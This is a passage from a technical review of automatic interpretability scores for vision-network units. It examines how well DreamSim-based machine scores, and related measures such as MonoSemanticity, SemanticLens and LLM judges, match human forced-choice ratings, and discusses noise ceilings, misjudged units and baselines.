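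This procedure can't produce a ceiling, because the HIS already contains the chance errors of real raters and the simulation adds a second round of error. It measures how well the MIS would match a noisier copy of the human data, so the result must be lower than the 0.80 for the real data. With the standard deviations in the table, it would be about 0.70 to 0.74. That would put the ceiling below DreamSim's actual result, but the published ceiling is above it.

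They probably calculated something other than what they describe. They may have used the MIS itself as the simulated raters' probability of a correct answer. Correlating those answers with the MIS gives a valid ceiling if the true human scores vary as much as the machine scores. This ceiling would be 0.82 if the MIS had a standard deviation of about 0.095. Or they may have correlated the simulated scores with the original HIS, which treats the noisy human scores as the truth and would give 0.88 to 0.92 for the spreads in the table. The workshop version and the final paper give the same description, so only the simulation code can show which calculation they ran.

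### Noise from the choice of images

Both the simulation and the standard formula treat a unit's thirty answers as independent. They aren't quite, because three people answered each of ten tasks. If some of a unit's tasks are much harder than others, its HIS also depends on which ten tasks it happened to get. Write *p* for the unit's average chance of a correct answer and τ for the standard deviation of that chance from task to task. The variance of the HIS is then

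*p*(1 − *p*)/30 + τ²/15

For *p* = 0.83 and τ = 0.2, this is 0.0074 instead of 0.0047. With a standard deviation of 0.15 between units, the ceiling falls from 0.89 back to 0.82.

Whether this extra term counts as noise depends on which tasks the machine score is computed from. A score computed from exactly the ten tasks that people saw could reflect that one of them was unusually hard, so the random choice of tasks wouldn't limit how well it predicts human scores. The MIS is computed from twenty tasks built by the same rules from the same kind of extreme photographs. It probably shares some of the chance variation in difficulty, so its ceiling should lie between the two values.

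The machine score has random error of its own. DreamSim always gives the same similarity for the same two photographs, but another draw of explanation images and queries would give a somewhat different MIS. Part of the gap between 0.80 and the ceiling may therefore come from the limited number of tasks, and averaging over several draws could reduce it without a better similarity model. *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) makes a similar point about neuroscience, where researchers routinely estimate the noise in brain recordings but neglect the reliability of the networks they compare with those recordings.

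One can test the human scores' reliability directly from the public answers, without the MIS, by splitting each unit's thirty answers into two halves, computing an HIS from each, and correlating the halves across units. The correlation should be about 0.51 if the ceiling for thirty answers is 0.82, and about 0.65 if it is 0.89. With 767 units, its standard error is under 0.03, small enough to tell the two apart. Keeping all of a task's answers in the same half would count differences between tasks as noise, while dividing each task's answers between the halves would mostly exclude those differences. Comparing the two results would show how much of the human scores' unreliability comes from the raters and how much from the images.

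## Which units does the machine score misjudge?

A correlation of 0.80 still allows large errors on some units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel publish eight examples from the IMI dataset, four with an MIS well above the human score and four with an MIS well below it.

| MIS compared with HIS | Model | Position in the network | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Clip ViT-B | Fourth block, output of the feedforward layer | 573 |
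| Too high | DenseNet-201 | Third block, layer 10, first normalization | 138 |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | Third block, layer 29, first convolution | 39 |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | Third block, layer 35, second normalization | 123 |
| Too low | Clip ResNet-50 | Last stage, second convolution | 430 |
| Too low | DenseNet-201 | Third block, layer 48, second convolution | 21 |
| Too low | DenseNet-201 | Third block, layer 48, first normalization | 1369 |
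| Too low | ViT-B | First block, second normalization | 358 |

The paper prints the twenty most and twenty least activating photographs for each of the eight units. The captions don't name the feature that each unit responds to or explain how the team picked the units. The photographs are also of limited help in finding out what went wrong, because they supply only one of the nine explanation images on each side of a task and none of the query images, which rank 181st to 200th from each end. A theme that is obvious in the top twenty may have faded by rank 180.

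Five of the eight units come from DenseNet-201, all from its third block, which contains about half its layers. If someone drew eight units at random from nine equally represented models, five or more would come from the same model less than 1% of the time. Either the MIS does worse on DenseNet-201, or Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had some other reason to choose from it. They don't break down the errors by model, layer or kind of feature, but readers could start to do so using the interactive plots on their project page, which show both scores for every IMI unit.

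In DenseNet, one error can also be counted many times. Each layer receives the channels of all earlier layers in its block and first normalizes them, which rescales each channel separately. At most, rescaling swaps the images that activate a channel most with those that activate it least, and this leaves the MIS unchanged. Unit 138 is one of 256 channels that enter the third block, so all 48 layers there should contain a copy of it with practically the same score and the same error.

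### Real errors and unlucky raters

Some large gaps between the MIS and the human scores come from chance in the human scores. A human score of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.07, so about 5% of the 767 units, or 38, would show a gap of more than 0.14 even if the MIS were exact.

That figure assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. If we instead count right answers in whole numbers out of 30, and assume every unit has a true score of 0.80, the figure is about 28 units. Roughly 20 of these would look overrated and 8 underrated, because a measured score can fall further below 0.80 than it can rise above it. Two or three units would get 17 or fewer answers right, and so look overrated by at least 0.23.

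The units with the largest gaps therefore tend to be ones whose human scores are off by chance. How much of a gap is real depends on how widely the human scores spread. At a correlation of 0.80, the standard deviation of the human scores around the best prediction from the MIS is 0.6 times their overall standard deviation. If the overall standard deviation is 0.15, the standard deviation around the prediction is 0.09 and the variance is 0.0081, of which chance accounts for about 0.0047. The other 42% is real error in the MIS, so a unit with an observed gap of 0.25 has an expected real gap of about 0.10. If the overall standard deviation is 0.12, only 9% of the variance is real error and the expected real gap is 0.02.

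The machine score's errors on the eight published units may thus be much smaller than they look. Collecting thirty more answers for each unit could settle this, and would cost about 30 dollars at the rate of the GoogLeNet estimate.

### Where DreamSim and people differ

DreamSim could overrate a unit if the unit's photographs share something that people overlook but that raises their similarity score. It could underrate a unit if people notice something in the photographs that hardly affects the score.

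In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) tested what their model's choices depend on by altering the images in their triplets and counting how often it still chose the same variant. Mirroring the reference image changed the fewest choices. Removing color, shading or structure changed more, and replacing the foreground with noise changed more than replacing the background did. On 10,000 triplets of ordinary photographs, DreamSim's choices depended more on people and distinct objects, and less on areas such as sky and road, than those of LPIPS and DISTS did. Color explained more of DreamSim's choices than it did for OpenCLIP and DINO, but less than for LPIPS and DISTS.

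*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) calls the preference for prominent objects a "foreground clarity bias". The machine score may therefore underrate units that respond to grass, water or sky. But people look at the foreground too, and Fu and colleagues didn't test their altered images on human raters. They warn that people may be sensitive to different attributes than DreamSim is.

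Fu and colleagues found that training on human judgments of synthetic images made the models agree less with people on THINGS, a collection of object photographs for which people chose the odd one out of three, though it improved agreement about low-level distortions such as blur. They suggest that quick judgments rest on appearance more than on category. Judging by their pay, raters in the unit experiment spend about eleven minutes on 55 trials, or twelve seconds each, which is long enough to notice that a violin and a drum are both instruments. DreamSim might therefore underrate a unit that responds to a category whose members look so different.

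DreamSim's training data also lacked close calls and triplets with varied subjects, both of which are common in unit tasks. Fu and colleagues removed the close calls by keeping only the 20,019 of 100,000 triplets on which at least six people agreed unanimously. All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by one category, while a unit's explanation images can show a dozen different things.

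Texture seems a less likely cause of misjudgment. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics rate two crops of one texture as more similar than a crop and a synthetic imitation. DreamSim did so most consistently, ahead of DISTS, a metric designed with texture in mind. But the test assumed how people would judge the images and collected no human ratings.

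Recent studies that collected human judgments mostly found that DreamSim agreed with them. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as the original. Low DreamSim distances predicted "same" answers, while pixel-level similarity didn't. For *UniSlider* (2026), people chose which of two edits had changed a picture more. DreamSim and a newer metric, TPIPS, matched their choices best, ahead of LPIPS and CLIP. *MS-GS* (2025), which used no human judgments for this check, reports that DreamSim is sensitive to blurring but barely affected by shifting an image a few pixels. All three papers compared versions of the same picture, which is easier than finding what nine different photographs have in common.

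A model's agreement with people on one visual task is a poor predictor of its agreement on another. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with published human data on four tasks, including picking the odd color and the odd object out of three. Among the image encoders, CLIP agreed best with people about objects and DINOv2 about color, but each was unremarkable on the other task. Across pairs of tasks, the models' rankings correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. Athreya and Malladi didn't test DreamSim, which combines CLIP models with DINOv2's predecessor, but their results make it likely that the errors of any similarity model depend on the kind of feature. *CLPIPS* (2026) likewise concludes that existing metrics fall short of people's judgments on specific tasks, and tunes LPIPS on human rankings from one of them.

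### How the formula combines similarities

Even with a perfect similarity model, the MIS could misjudge units because it averages over nine explanation images. Averaging puts units with mixed responses at a disadvantage, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes these hard-to-interpret units as ubiquitous.

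Suppose that two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.60, all other pairs have a similarity of 0.15, and the negative images have nothing in common. If all nine positive images show one concept, the positive query is 0.45 more similar to the positive set than to the negative set, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.94. If they show three concepts three times each, the difference is 0.15 and the probability is 0.72. If they show nine different concepts, the probability is 0.58, close to chance. These probabilities assume that the formula divides by α, which is the more plausible reading. A person who looks for any good match could get all these tasks right, since at least one of the nine images always shows the same concept as the query.

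The formula could overrate units when only the negative images have something in common. If the negative images all show objects on white backgrounds and the positive images are a random mixture, the negative query is 0.45 closer to its own set, and the formula again gives a probability of 0.94. A rater has to rule out the negative query to reach the correct answer, and only a few of Borowski and colleagues' participants described doing that. Others may look for a common feature in the positive images, find none and guess.

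### Small patterns

DreamSim represents each photograph as a single list of numbers, which may also lose small patterns. One of its networks, CLIP, divides the picture into a grid of 49 squares and then summarizes them together. If a unit responds to an animal's eye, the eye may fill less than one square and leave little trace in the summary. But a person can compare nine photographs side by side and see that each contains an eye.

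There is little evidence for this cause. Fu and colleagues tested whole foregrounds and backgrounds, not small details. Borowski and colleagues found that tiny details made units hard for people as well, which would lower both scores and leave no gap between them. Small patterns may also be rarer than expected among a convolutional unit's top photographs, because the unit's response is averaged over positions. A pattern in one position of a 14 × 14 grid contributes only 1/196 of its strength, so photographs with the pattern in many places tend to rank higher.

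### Testing the causes on the IMI data

IMI includes the query and explanation images, so researchers can recompute the machine's probabilities for the same ten tasks that people saw. This removes differences that arise only because the MIS uses other tasks. Researchers can also use half of each unit's human answers to pick the overrated and underrated units and the other half to measure their gaps, which keeps chance errors in the human scores from distorting the result.

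Each suspected cause then predicts what should happen when one changes the calculation:

| Suspected cause | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim relies too much on color | Turn all images gray | Overrated units lose more than other units |
| DreamSim neglects backgrounds | Mask the main objects | Underrated units gain |
| Averaging hides a good match | Use the highest of the nine similarities and refit α | Underrated units gain |
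| Raters don't work by elimination | Use only the positive query's similarities and refit α | Overrated units lose |
| The shared pattern is small | Crop each image around the unit's strongest response | Underrated units gain |

Comparing DreamSim with LPIPS and DISTS is another way to check why a unit is misjudged. If DreamSim's score for a unit is too low and DISTS's isn't, DreamSim's features are a likely cause. If all three scores are off by a similar amount, averaging or chance error in the human score is a more plausible cause, since all three models share the formula and the human data.

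The confidence ratings could help explain the overrated units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that when photographs served as explanations, confident answers were more often correct for almost all models. Hesitant wrong answers would suggest that raters saw no pattern, while confident wrong answers would suggest that they followed a different pattern from the one DreamSim used.

Any effect will look weaker than it is, because so much of each gap is chance. If a property of units, such as the size of the pattern, has a correlation of 0.3 with the real errors, its correlation with the observed gaps would be only 0.09 to 0.19 under the two assumptions about spread used above. With 767 units the standard error is about 0.04, so IMI is large enough to detect an effect of that size. But thirty answers are too few to explain an individual case such as unit 573.

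## How do other automatic raters work, and do they agree?

Several other automatic raters are related to the MIS, but most of them drop the forced-choice task and measure how similar a unit's most activating images look. A newer approach gives the images to a general-purpose model and asks it to judge them. If the MIS misjudges a unit, a method that uses other images or combines the similarities differently could score it more accurately.

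### The similarity of the top five images

The oldest of these scores is the interpretability index, which Klindt and colleagues published in 2023, a year before the MIS. It takes the *M* = 5 images in a dataset that activate a unit most and adds up their similarities:

II = (1/*M*) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* sim(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

Both sums run over the five images. Klindt and colleagues call the result an average pairwise similarity, but the formula divides by five instead of by the number of pairs, and it includes each image's similarity to itself. This affects the scale of the index but not the ranking of the units.

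The similarity measure can be LPIPS, the closeness of two images' average colors, or whether the images have the same class label. The index requires only a list of images and the responses to them, so it also works for brains. Klindt and colleagues applied it to recordings from 449 sites in macaque visual cortex.

Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against people by simulating a rater on the IMI tasks for ResNet-50. For each query, the simulated rater finds the highest similarity to any of the nine positive explanation images, then picks the query with the higher value. It ignores the negative images. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well the simulated rater predicted people's choices. The AUC reached 0.71 in two early layers, but the predictions were worse in later layers, so they limited the rest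 of their work on artificial networks to an early layer.

The simulated rater uses the maximum, whereas the MIS uses the mean. The simulated rater's modest AUC doesn't show that the maximum is a bad choice, because its similarity model, LPIPS, could also explain the result. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tested three similarity models with the mean, LPIPS was the weakest for single units.

The check also covers the simulated choices, not the index, for which Klindt and colleagues report no correlation with human scores. They preferred the index because the simulated rater often got every task right, so its scores could not distinguish between good units. The MIS has less of this problem because it averages probabilities.

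### Weighting every image by its activation

Five images are few, but any fixed number suits some units better than others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a number. Their MonoSemanticity score uses all images and gives more weight to those that activate the unit more.

They designed it for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a new and usually larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope that each of these units is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept.

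The score needs an image encoder, a network that turns each image into an arrow as DreamSim does. Pach and colleagues mostly use DINOv2. Write *s* for the cosine between two images' arrows and *a* for the unit's activation, rescaled so that its lowest value in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is then

MS = Σ *aₙaₘsₙₘ* / Σ *aₙaₘ*

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but this can't be how they computed the published scores. If a unit were fully active on 50 identical images out of 50,000 and silent on the rest, the printed formula would give about one millionth. The best published scores are 1.00.

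The weighting works as intended for SAE units. In an SAE with 3,072 units, of which about 20 are active per image, the average unit is active on about 325 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The other photographs have zero weight, so the score describes only the ones that activate the unit.

Ordinary neurons are rarely inactive, and their activations spread around a middle value. A typical photograph therefore has a weight near 0.5, and almost every pair in the dataset affects the score. If the activations follow a bell curve, pairs among the 200 most activating photographs account for only about 0.005% of the total weight, so the score would hardly change even if all 200 showed the same dog.

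The published numbers fit this explanation. In the last layer of a large CLIP model, ordinary neurons average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, so they all score nearly the same. Yet in the IMI experiment, raters got about 80% of tasks right on units of a smaller CLIP model. Pach and colleagues report that SAE units score far higher than ordinary neurons. Part of that gap is probably due to how rarely SAE units activate, and sparseness did not predict human scores in IMI.

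Units that activate very rarely pose a different problem. In the widest SAEs, the best unit scores 1.00 and the worst scores between −0.10 and −0.14. Units that respond to only two or three photographs would produce both extremes. For example, two near-duplicates are enough for a score close to 1.

For the comparison with people, Pach and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activate one unit, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions, from 71 workers in total, and took the majority answer to each. At two cents an answer, the study cost about 60 dollars before fees.

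The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose steadily as the difference grew. For differences between 0.8 and 0.9, agreement was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix.

The 79% agreement depends on the mix of pairs. Pach and colleagues chose pairs so that small and large score differences were about equally common, but most units of an SAE have similar scores. In one SAE from the study, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17. If they follow a bell curve, two random units differ by less than 0.2 about 60% of the time, and the expected agreement for random pairs is about 67%. Some of the disagreement will be noise from having only three voters. Workers judged whether a set of images looked alike and didn't have to predict a unit's response to a new image, so their task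 was less demanding than the forced-choice task.

### Clarity and polysemanticity

A low average similarity among a unit's images can mean that the unit responds to two distinct things or that the images have nothing in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that together can separate these cases.

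One automatic rater first crops each of a unit's top images to the part that caused the activation, which it finds by tracing the activation back to the pixels. This should help with small patterns, such as an animal's eye. An encoder then turns the cropped images into vectors. For ImageNet, 30 images per unit were enough for the average vector to stabilize.

Clarity is the average cosine over all pairs of a unit's images. No one has to compute the pairs, because the same number follows from the average arrow *m* of the *n* images, after scaling each arrow to length 1:

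clarity = *n*/(*n* − 1) · (‖*m*‖² − 1/*n*)

If all arrows point the same way, *m* has length 1 and clarity is 1. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel and *m* is short. The MIS also depends on average arrows.

To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues sort the images into two clusters by their vectors, add up the vectors in each cluster, and take 1 minus the cosine between the two sums. The table below applies both measures to four invented units, each with 30 images split into two clusters of 15. Two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.60, and two unrelated images have a similarity of 0.15.

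| Unit's images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Two concepts, 15 images each | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| A vague theme (all pairs at 0.37) | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Nothing in common | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The second and third units have the same clarity and very different polysemanticity. The fourth is the hardest to interpret, but its polysemanticity is well below that of the two-concept unit, so a low value is good news only if clarity is high. (A real clustering method would look for the widest split, which would raise the last two values somewhat.)

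Dreyer and colleagues tested their measures in separate user studies with more than 218 workers on Mechanical Turk. The correlations with people's judgments were above 0.74, and newer and better CLIP models matched people more closely.

In another task, participants saw three concepts and had to find the outlier. The measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the measures can be more reliable than people, though they add that workers paid by the task tend to hurry. Doing better than people is useful in a substitute rater when it corrects for haste, but a measure that finds outliers even careful people would miss overrates units that people find confusing.

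### Finding the odd image out

If a thousand units in a network all responded to dogs, each might get an excellent score, although together they would explain very little. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026), presented as a conference poster in May, has one task for single units and another for sets of units.

In the first task, odd-one-out, a similarity model such as DreamSim or LPIPS is used to pick out the image that doesn't belong with a unit's most activating ones. The more consistent those images are, the easier the outlier is to find. The second task, cross-odd-one-out, measures the diversity of a set of units to estimate how many distinct concepts the set covers. If two units respond to the same thing, their images should be hard to tell apart.

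The abstract reports no scores and no new comparison with people. DreamSim's performance on the IMI tasks, which offer only two queries, doesn't show how well it finds an outlier in a group.

SemanticLens also scores the redundancy of a set of units. It finds each unit's closest match in the set, by the cosine between their average vectors, and averages these cosines over the set. Dreyer and colleagues point out that two units with similar meanings may still play different roles. A zebra's stripes resemble those of a striped fish, but a network that has to distinguish the two animals may need a unit for each.

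### A vision-language model as judge

Similarity scores compare images without identifying what they share. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, can be asked directly what the images have in common. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether units of vision models are monosemantic.

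The judge receives the 20 images that activate a unit most, each with a heatmap of where the unit responds. It outputs a yes or no on whether a single visual feature explains all the responses, along with a short description. The images come from a set of 50,000 generated pictures of ImageNet classes.

Dravid and colleagues used the judge to study units whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. As models grew, GPT-5.4 rated a larger share of these units as monosemantic, but a smaller share of the other units.

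The share of units that pass falls as the judge sees more images. Dravid and colleagues varied the number from 2 to 50, and the rates began to settle around 20. The gap between the two groups of units stayed about the same throughout. The share also depends on the prompt, which allows a texture or another hard-to-name pattern to count as a single feature. Fewer units would presumably pass under a stricter prompt. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that whether a unit for cats and dogs is monosemantic depends on whether "mammal" counts as one concept, so they rely on trends between groups rather than on the rates themselves.

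The judge, GPT-5.4, was tested against the units' real activations instead of against people. After studying a unit's top 20 images, it classified ten new ones, shown without heatmaps. Five were the next most activating images and five came from the less activating half of the dataset. It classified 79% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When it predicted that an image would activate the unit, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed 30% of the activating images.

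So GPT-5.4 can often identify what a unit responds to. Its yes-or-no verdicts would have support if its predictions were better for the units it labeled monosemantic, but Dravid and colleagues don't report whether they were. The test also doesn't show that people would reach the same verdicts, especially since the raters in IMI had no heatmaps.

### Language models and text

The most direct comparison between general models and people comes from text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, studied SAE units from a small language model with a task called intruder detection. An evaluator reads five short passages, four that activate the unit and one, the intruder, that doesn't. The words that activate the unit are highlighted, and random words are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. A unit's score is the share of trials in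 which the evaluator finds the intruder. Random guessing would score 20% on average.

The four passages in a trial come from the same tenth of the unit's activation range, and different trials use different tenths, so the score covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The MIS uses only photographs from the two extremes.

The authors served as the human raters. On 56 units, they found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% among the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, did the same task, and its scores correlated with the human scores (Pearson 0.84, Spearman 0.85). People mostly scored higher than the model, so there was little sign that it used patterns people can't see.

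With 56 units, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.04. The human scores rest on only 10 to 20 trials per unit, but the units differ so much that the noise ceiling is still around 0.9. The agreement is therefore close to that ceiling, at least for two raters who designed the task themselves. In a smaller comparison on 40 units, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. Scores from a weaker evaluator, Llama 3.1 8b, correlated at only 0.64 with the human scores.

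Paulo and Belrose also tried a measure similar to the MIS on text. They replaced DreamSim with a small embedding model, which turns passages into vectors, and measured how much closer each query was to the examples of its own kind than to the others. The resulting scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.48 and were close to chance for most of the activation range.

Their explanation is that the small model summarizes the whole passage and gives little weight to the highlighted words, even though a unit may respond to just one of them. This makes it more plausible that DreamSim misses small patterns in photographs, but DreamSim matches human scores much better than the text model does.

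### Encoders that find everything similar

A cosine similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every encoder. In some encoders, the image vectors cluster around a few directions, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call such encoders anisotropic.

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine between images was 0.07 in the DINOv3 encoder, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. MonoSemanticity scores were also highest when computed with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the units came from.

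The results of Pach and colleagues show this effect. The units of one of their SAEs average 0.16 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.59 with CLIP, while ordinary neurons average 0.01 and 0.48. Most of the increase is a shift that affects every unit. If the scores are rescaled so that the ordinary neurons' average is 0 and the maximum is still 1, the SAE's averages are much closer, at 0.15 with DINOv2 and 0.21 with CLIP.

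A uniform shift does no harm if all scores come from one encoder, because the units keep their order. In the user study, the MonoSemanticity score agreed with people about as often whichever encoder was used. Comparing scores from different encoders can be misleading, for instance when each model is the encoder for its own units.

The MIS is less affected, because a uniform shift in the cosines cancels out of the difference Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. But crowding also narrows the range of the cosines, which shrinks the difference, so anyone who replaces DreamSim with another encoder has to refit α.

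Crowding isn't always uniform, so it can also change how units rank. Filus and Pokuciński show units whose top images look unrelated even though their MonoSemanticity scores under CLIP are fairly high. Their measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses no encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE units that the image activates above their average level. The overlap of two images is the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. A unit's score is the average overlap across up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

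The idea is that a unit for wings will usually be active together with units for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic unit will be active with different units in different images. However, a unit that responds to red in all kinds of scenes would also be active with different units, so it would get a low score despite having a single clear meaning.

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing units, but collected no human ratings. They trained a simple classifier on each SAE's activations, switched off the four units that mattered most for a class, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, this drop correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the average MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, which are less anisotropic, the MonoSemanticity score was a slightly better predictor. SAEs with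 fewer active units tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops in accuracy, so sparsity may account for part of these correlations.

### How far the scores agree

For single units, the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores agree well in some SAEs and poorly in others. Their Spearman correlations range from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP.

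In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common SAE metrics, including the MonoSemanticity score, on photographs of birds, 100 ImageNet classes and a general collection of objects. The metrics did not correlate with one another or with a new score that the team had validated in a user study.

The new score adapts the autointerpretability score, a method from language models. A captioning model describes every patch of an image. A language model takes the captions and activations for five of a unit's top images and generates an explanation of what the unit seems to respond to. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the unit's activation on each patch of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

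Some of the metrics in the comparison, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs the original activations, unsurprisingly don't measure what people understand, since they were never meant to. The MonoSemanticity score's result is harder to explain because the score agreed with people in its own study.

Weak agreement between two scores doesn't by itself show that either is bad. Two scores that each correlate at 0.80 with human scores can correlate as weakly as 0.28 with each other if they make different errors. But if two scores don't correlate at all, their squared correlations with the human scores can't add up to more than 1, so the correlations themselves can't both exceed 0.71. For any single human measure, at least one of the MonoSemanticity and autointerpretability scores must therefore be a mediocre guide on the units that Chiaburu and colleagues studied.

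There are reasons to doubt either score. The MonoSemanticity score compares whole photographs, while these SAEs were trained on patches. In a collection where every photograph shows a bird, whole photographs look alike for almost any unit. The autointerpretability score depends on captions, so a unit for a texture that the captions never mention will seem uninterpretable. The two user studies may also have measured different things, since participants in one judged which set of images looked more alike, while the other concerned written explanations.

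The table sets the scores side by side, with the MIS in the first row for comparison.

| Score | Check against people | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | Correlation of 0.80 on IMI units | Whether overall similarity separates a unit's two extremes | Units with several concepts; small patterns |
| Interpretability index | AUC up to 0.71 for simulated choices; none for the index | A theme in the top five images | A theme that disappears after the fifth image |
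| MonoSemanticity score | 79% agreement on 1,000 pairs | A theme across all images that activate a sparse unit | Themes of neurons that are rarely silent |
| SemanticLens clarity | Correlation above 0.74 | A theme in the relevant part of each image | Whether a low value means several themes or none |
| SemanticLens polysemanticity | Correlation above 0.74 | Two separate themes | Whether either theme is clear |
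| AutoPsych | None of its own | Consistent images; duplicate units in a set | Themes that the similarity model ignores |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | None; predicts activations with 79% accuracy | Local or abstract features | Degrees of interpretability, since it answers yes or no |
| Intruder detection (text) | Correlation of 0.84 on 56 units | Patterns at weak and strong activations | How narrow the concept is |
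| Tversky score | None | SAE units that keep the same company | One feature in varied surroundings |
| Autointerpretability score | User study | Concepts that appear in captions | Patterns that captions leave out |

The figures in the second column aren't comparable, because each study used different units and images and asked raters a different question. A fair comparison would apply every image-based score to the IMI units. Of the scores in the table, only the MIS has a published correlation with those units' human scores. Computing the others would take little effort, except that the two scores built on SAE activations would first need SAEs for the nine models. The comparison would also show whether the scores make different errors. If they do, an average of several could predict the human scores better than any one of them.

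## Does a high score show that people understand the unit?

An automatic rater that matched people perfectly would still measure only what the human task measures. In the forced-choice task, people sort two photographs. If they can do this without knowing what the unit responds to, the unit will still get a high HIS, and a good automatic rater will give it a high MIS.

### Right answers without the feature

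Raters only have to match pictures. If the positive photographs all show birds, a rater can pick the query with a bird in it without knowing which part of the scene activates the unit.

A rater can sometimes answer without using the positive photographs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) includes a trial in which the negative photographs clearly point to corn, while it is hard to say what the positive ones have in common. A rater who answers by elimination learns only that the unit is not a corn detector.

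Colin and colleagues tested how often people could choose correctly by elimination alone, using units of two IMI models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. They replaced the positive explanation images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal little about what activates the unit. Raters should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53% for ViT-B.

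Colin and colleagues conclude that each model has its own chance level, so raw accuracies from different models aren't comparable. In the original experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its chance level and ViT-B's is 27 points above its own, which reverses their order.

A small example shows how the baseline distorts a comparison, and also why subtracting it isn't the right correction. Let *k* be the share of trials in which raters recognize the unit's feature, and *b* the share they get right when they don't. Then

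accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*

Suppose people understand the units of two models, A and B, equally well, with *k* = 0.5 for both. A's negative photographs have an obvious theme more often than B's, so *b* is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Raters will score 80% on A and 75% on B, so A will look more interpretable. Subtracting the baselines leaves 20 points for A and 25 for B, which makes B look more interpretable, even though people understand both equally well.

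Solving for *k* gives (accuracy − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which is 0.5 for both models, as it should be. For the real ResNet-50 and ViT-B, it is 0.57 for both. So the control experiment removes ResNet-50's lead, which was only three points, but doesn't show that ViT-B is ahead. The 0.57 itself may be more important, because if the formula is roughly right, people recognized the feature in little more than half the trials, although they answered more than 80% correctly.

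Elimination can reflect some understanding of a unit, since a rater who knows that corn produces the unit's lowest activation has learned something true about it. But in ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks, a later step sets negative activations to zero, so differences among the lowest activations often don't affect the rest of the network. Researchers also usually want to know whether people understand what activates a unit, and a score that mixes this with knowledge of what produces low activations doesn't show that.

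The MIS has the same problem, probably in a stronger form, because its formula always uses the negative images and only some people do. Researchers could easily measure its baselines by replacing the positive images with middle-ranked photographs and recomputing the score for every model from the stored activations and image features. The human baselines of 60% and 53% are no substitute, because elimination may raise the MIS more than it raises people's scores.

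An untrained network provides another baseline. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that a ResNet-50 scores above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units depend on color. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything, even though color is a valid description of what such a unit responds to. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes this control in a forced-choice experiment, in which people matched clusters of 24 photographs for the channels of four networks with the same architecture, one of them untrained.

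### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also computed a harder version of the MIS, using queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the unit's activations. About 26,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than a query at the 98th percentile, compared with fewer than 200 for a standard query.

Scores fall sharply. The highest model average drops from about 0.91 to about 0.80, roughly what the worst models score on the standard version.

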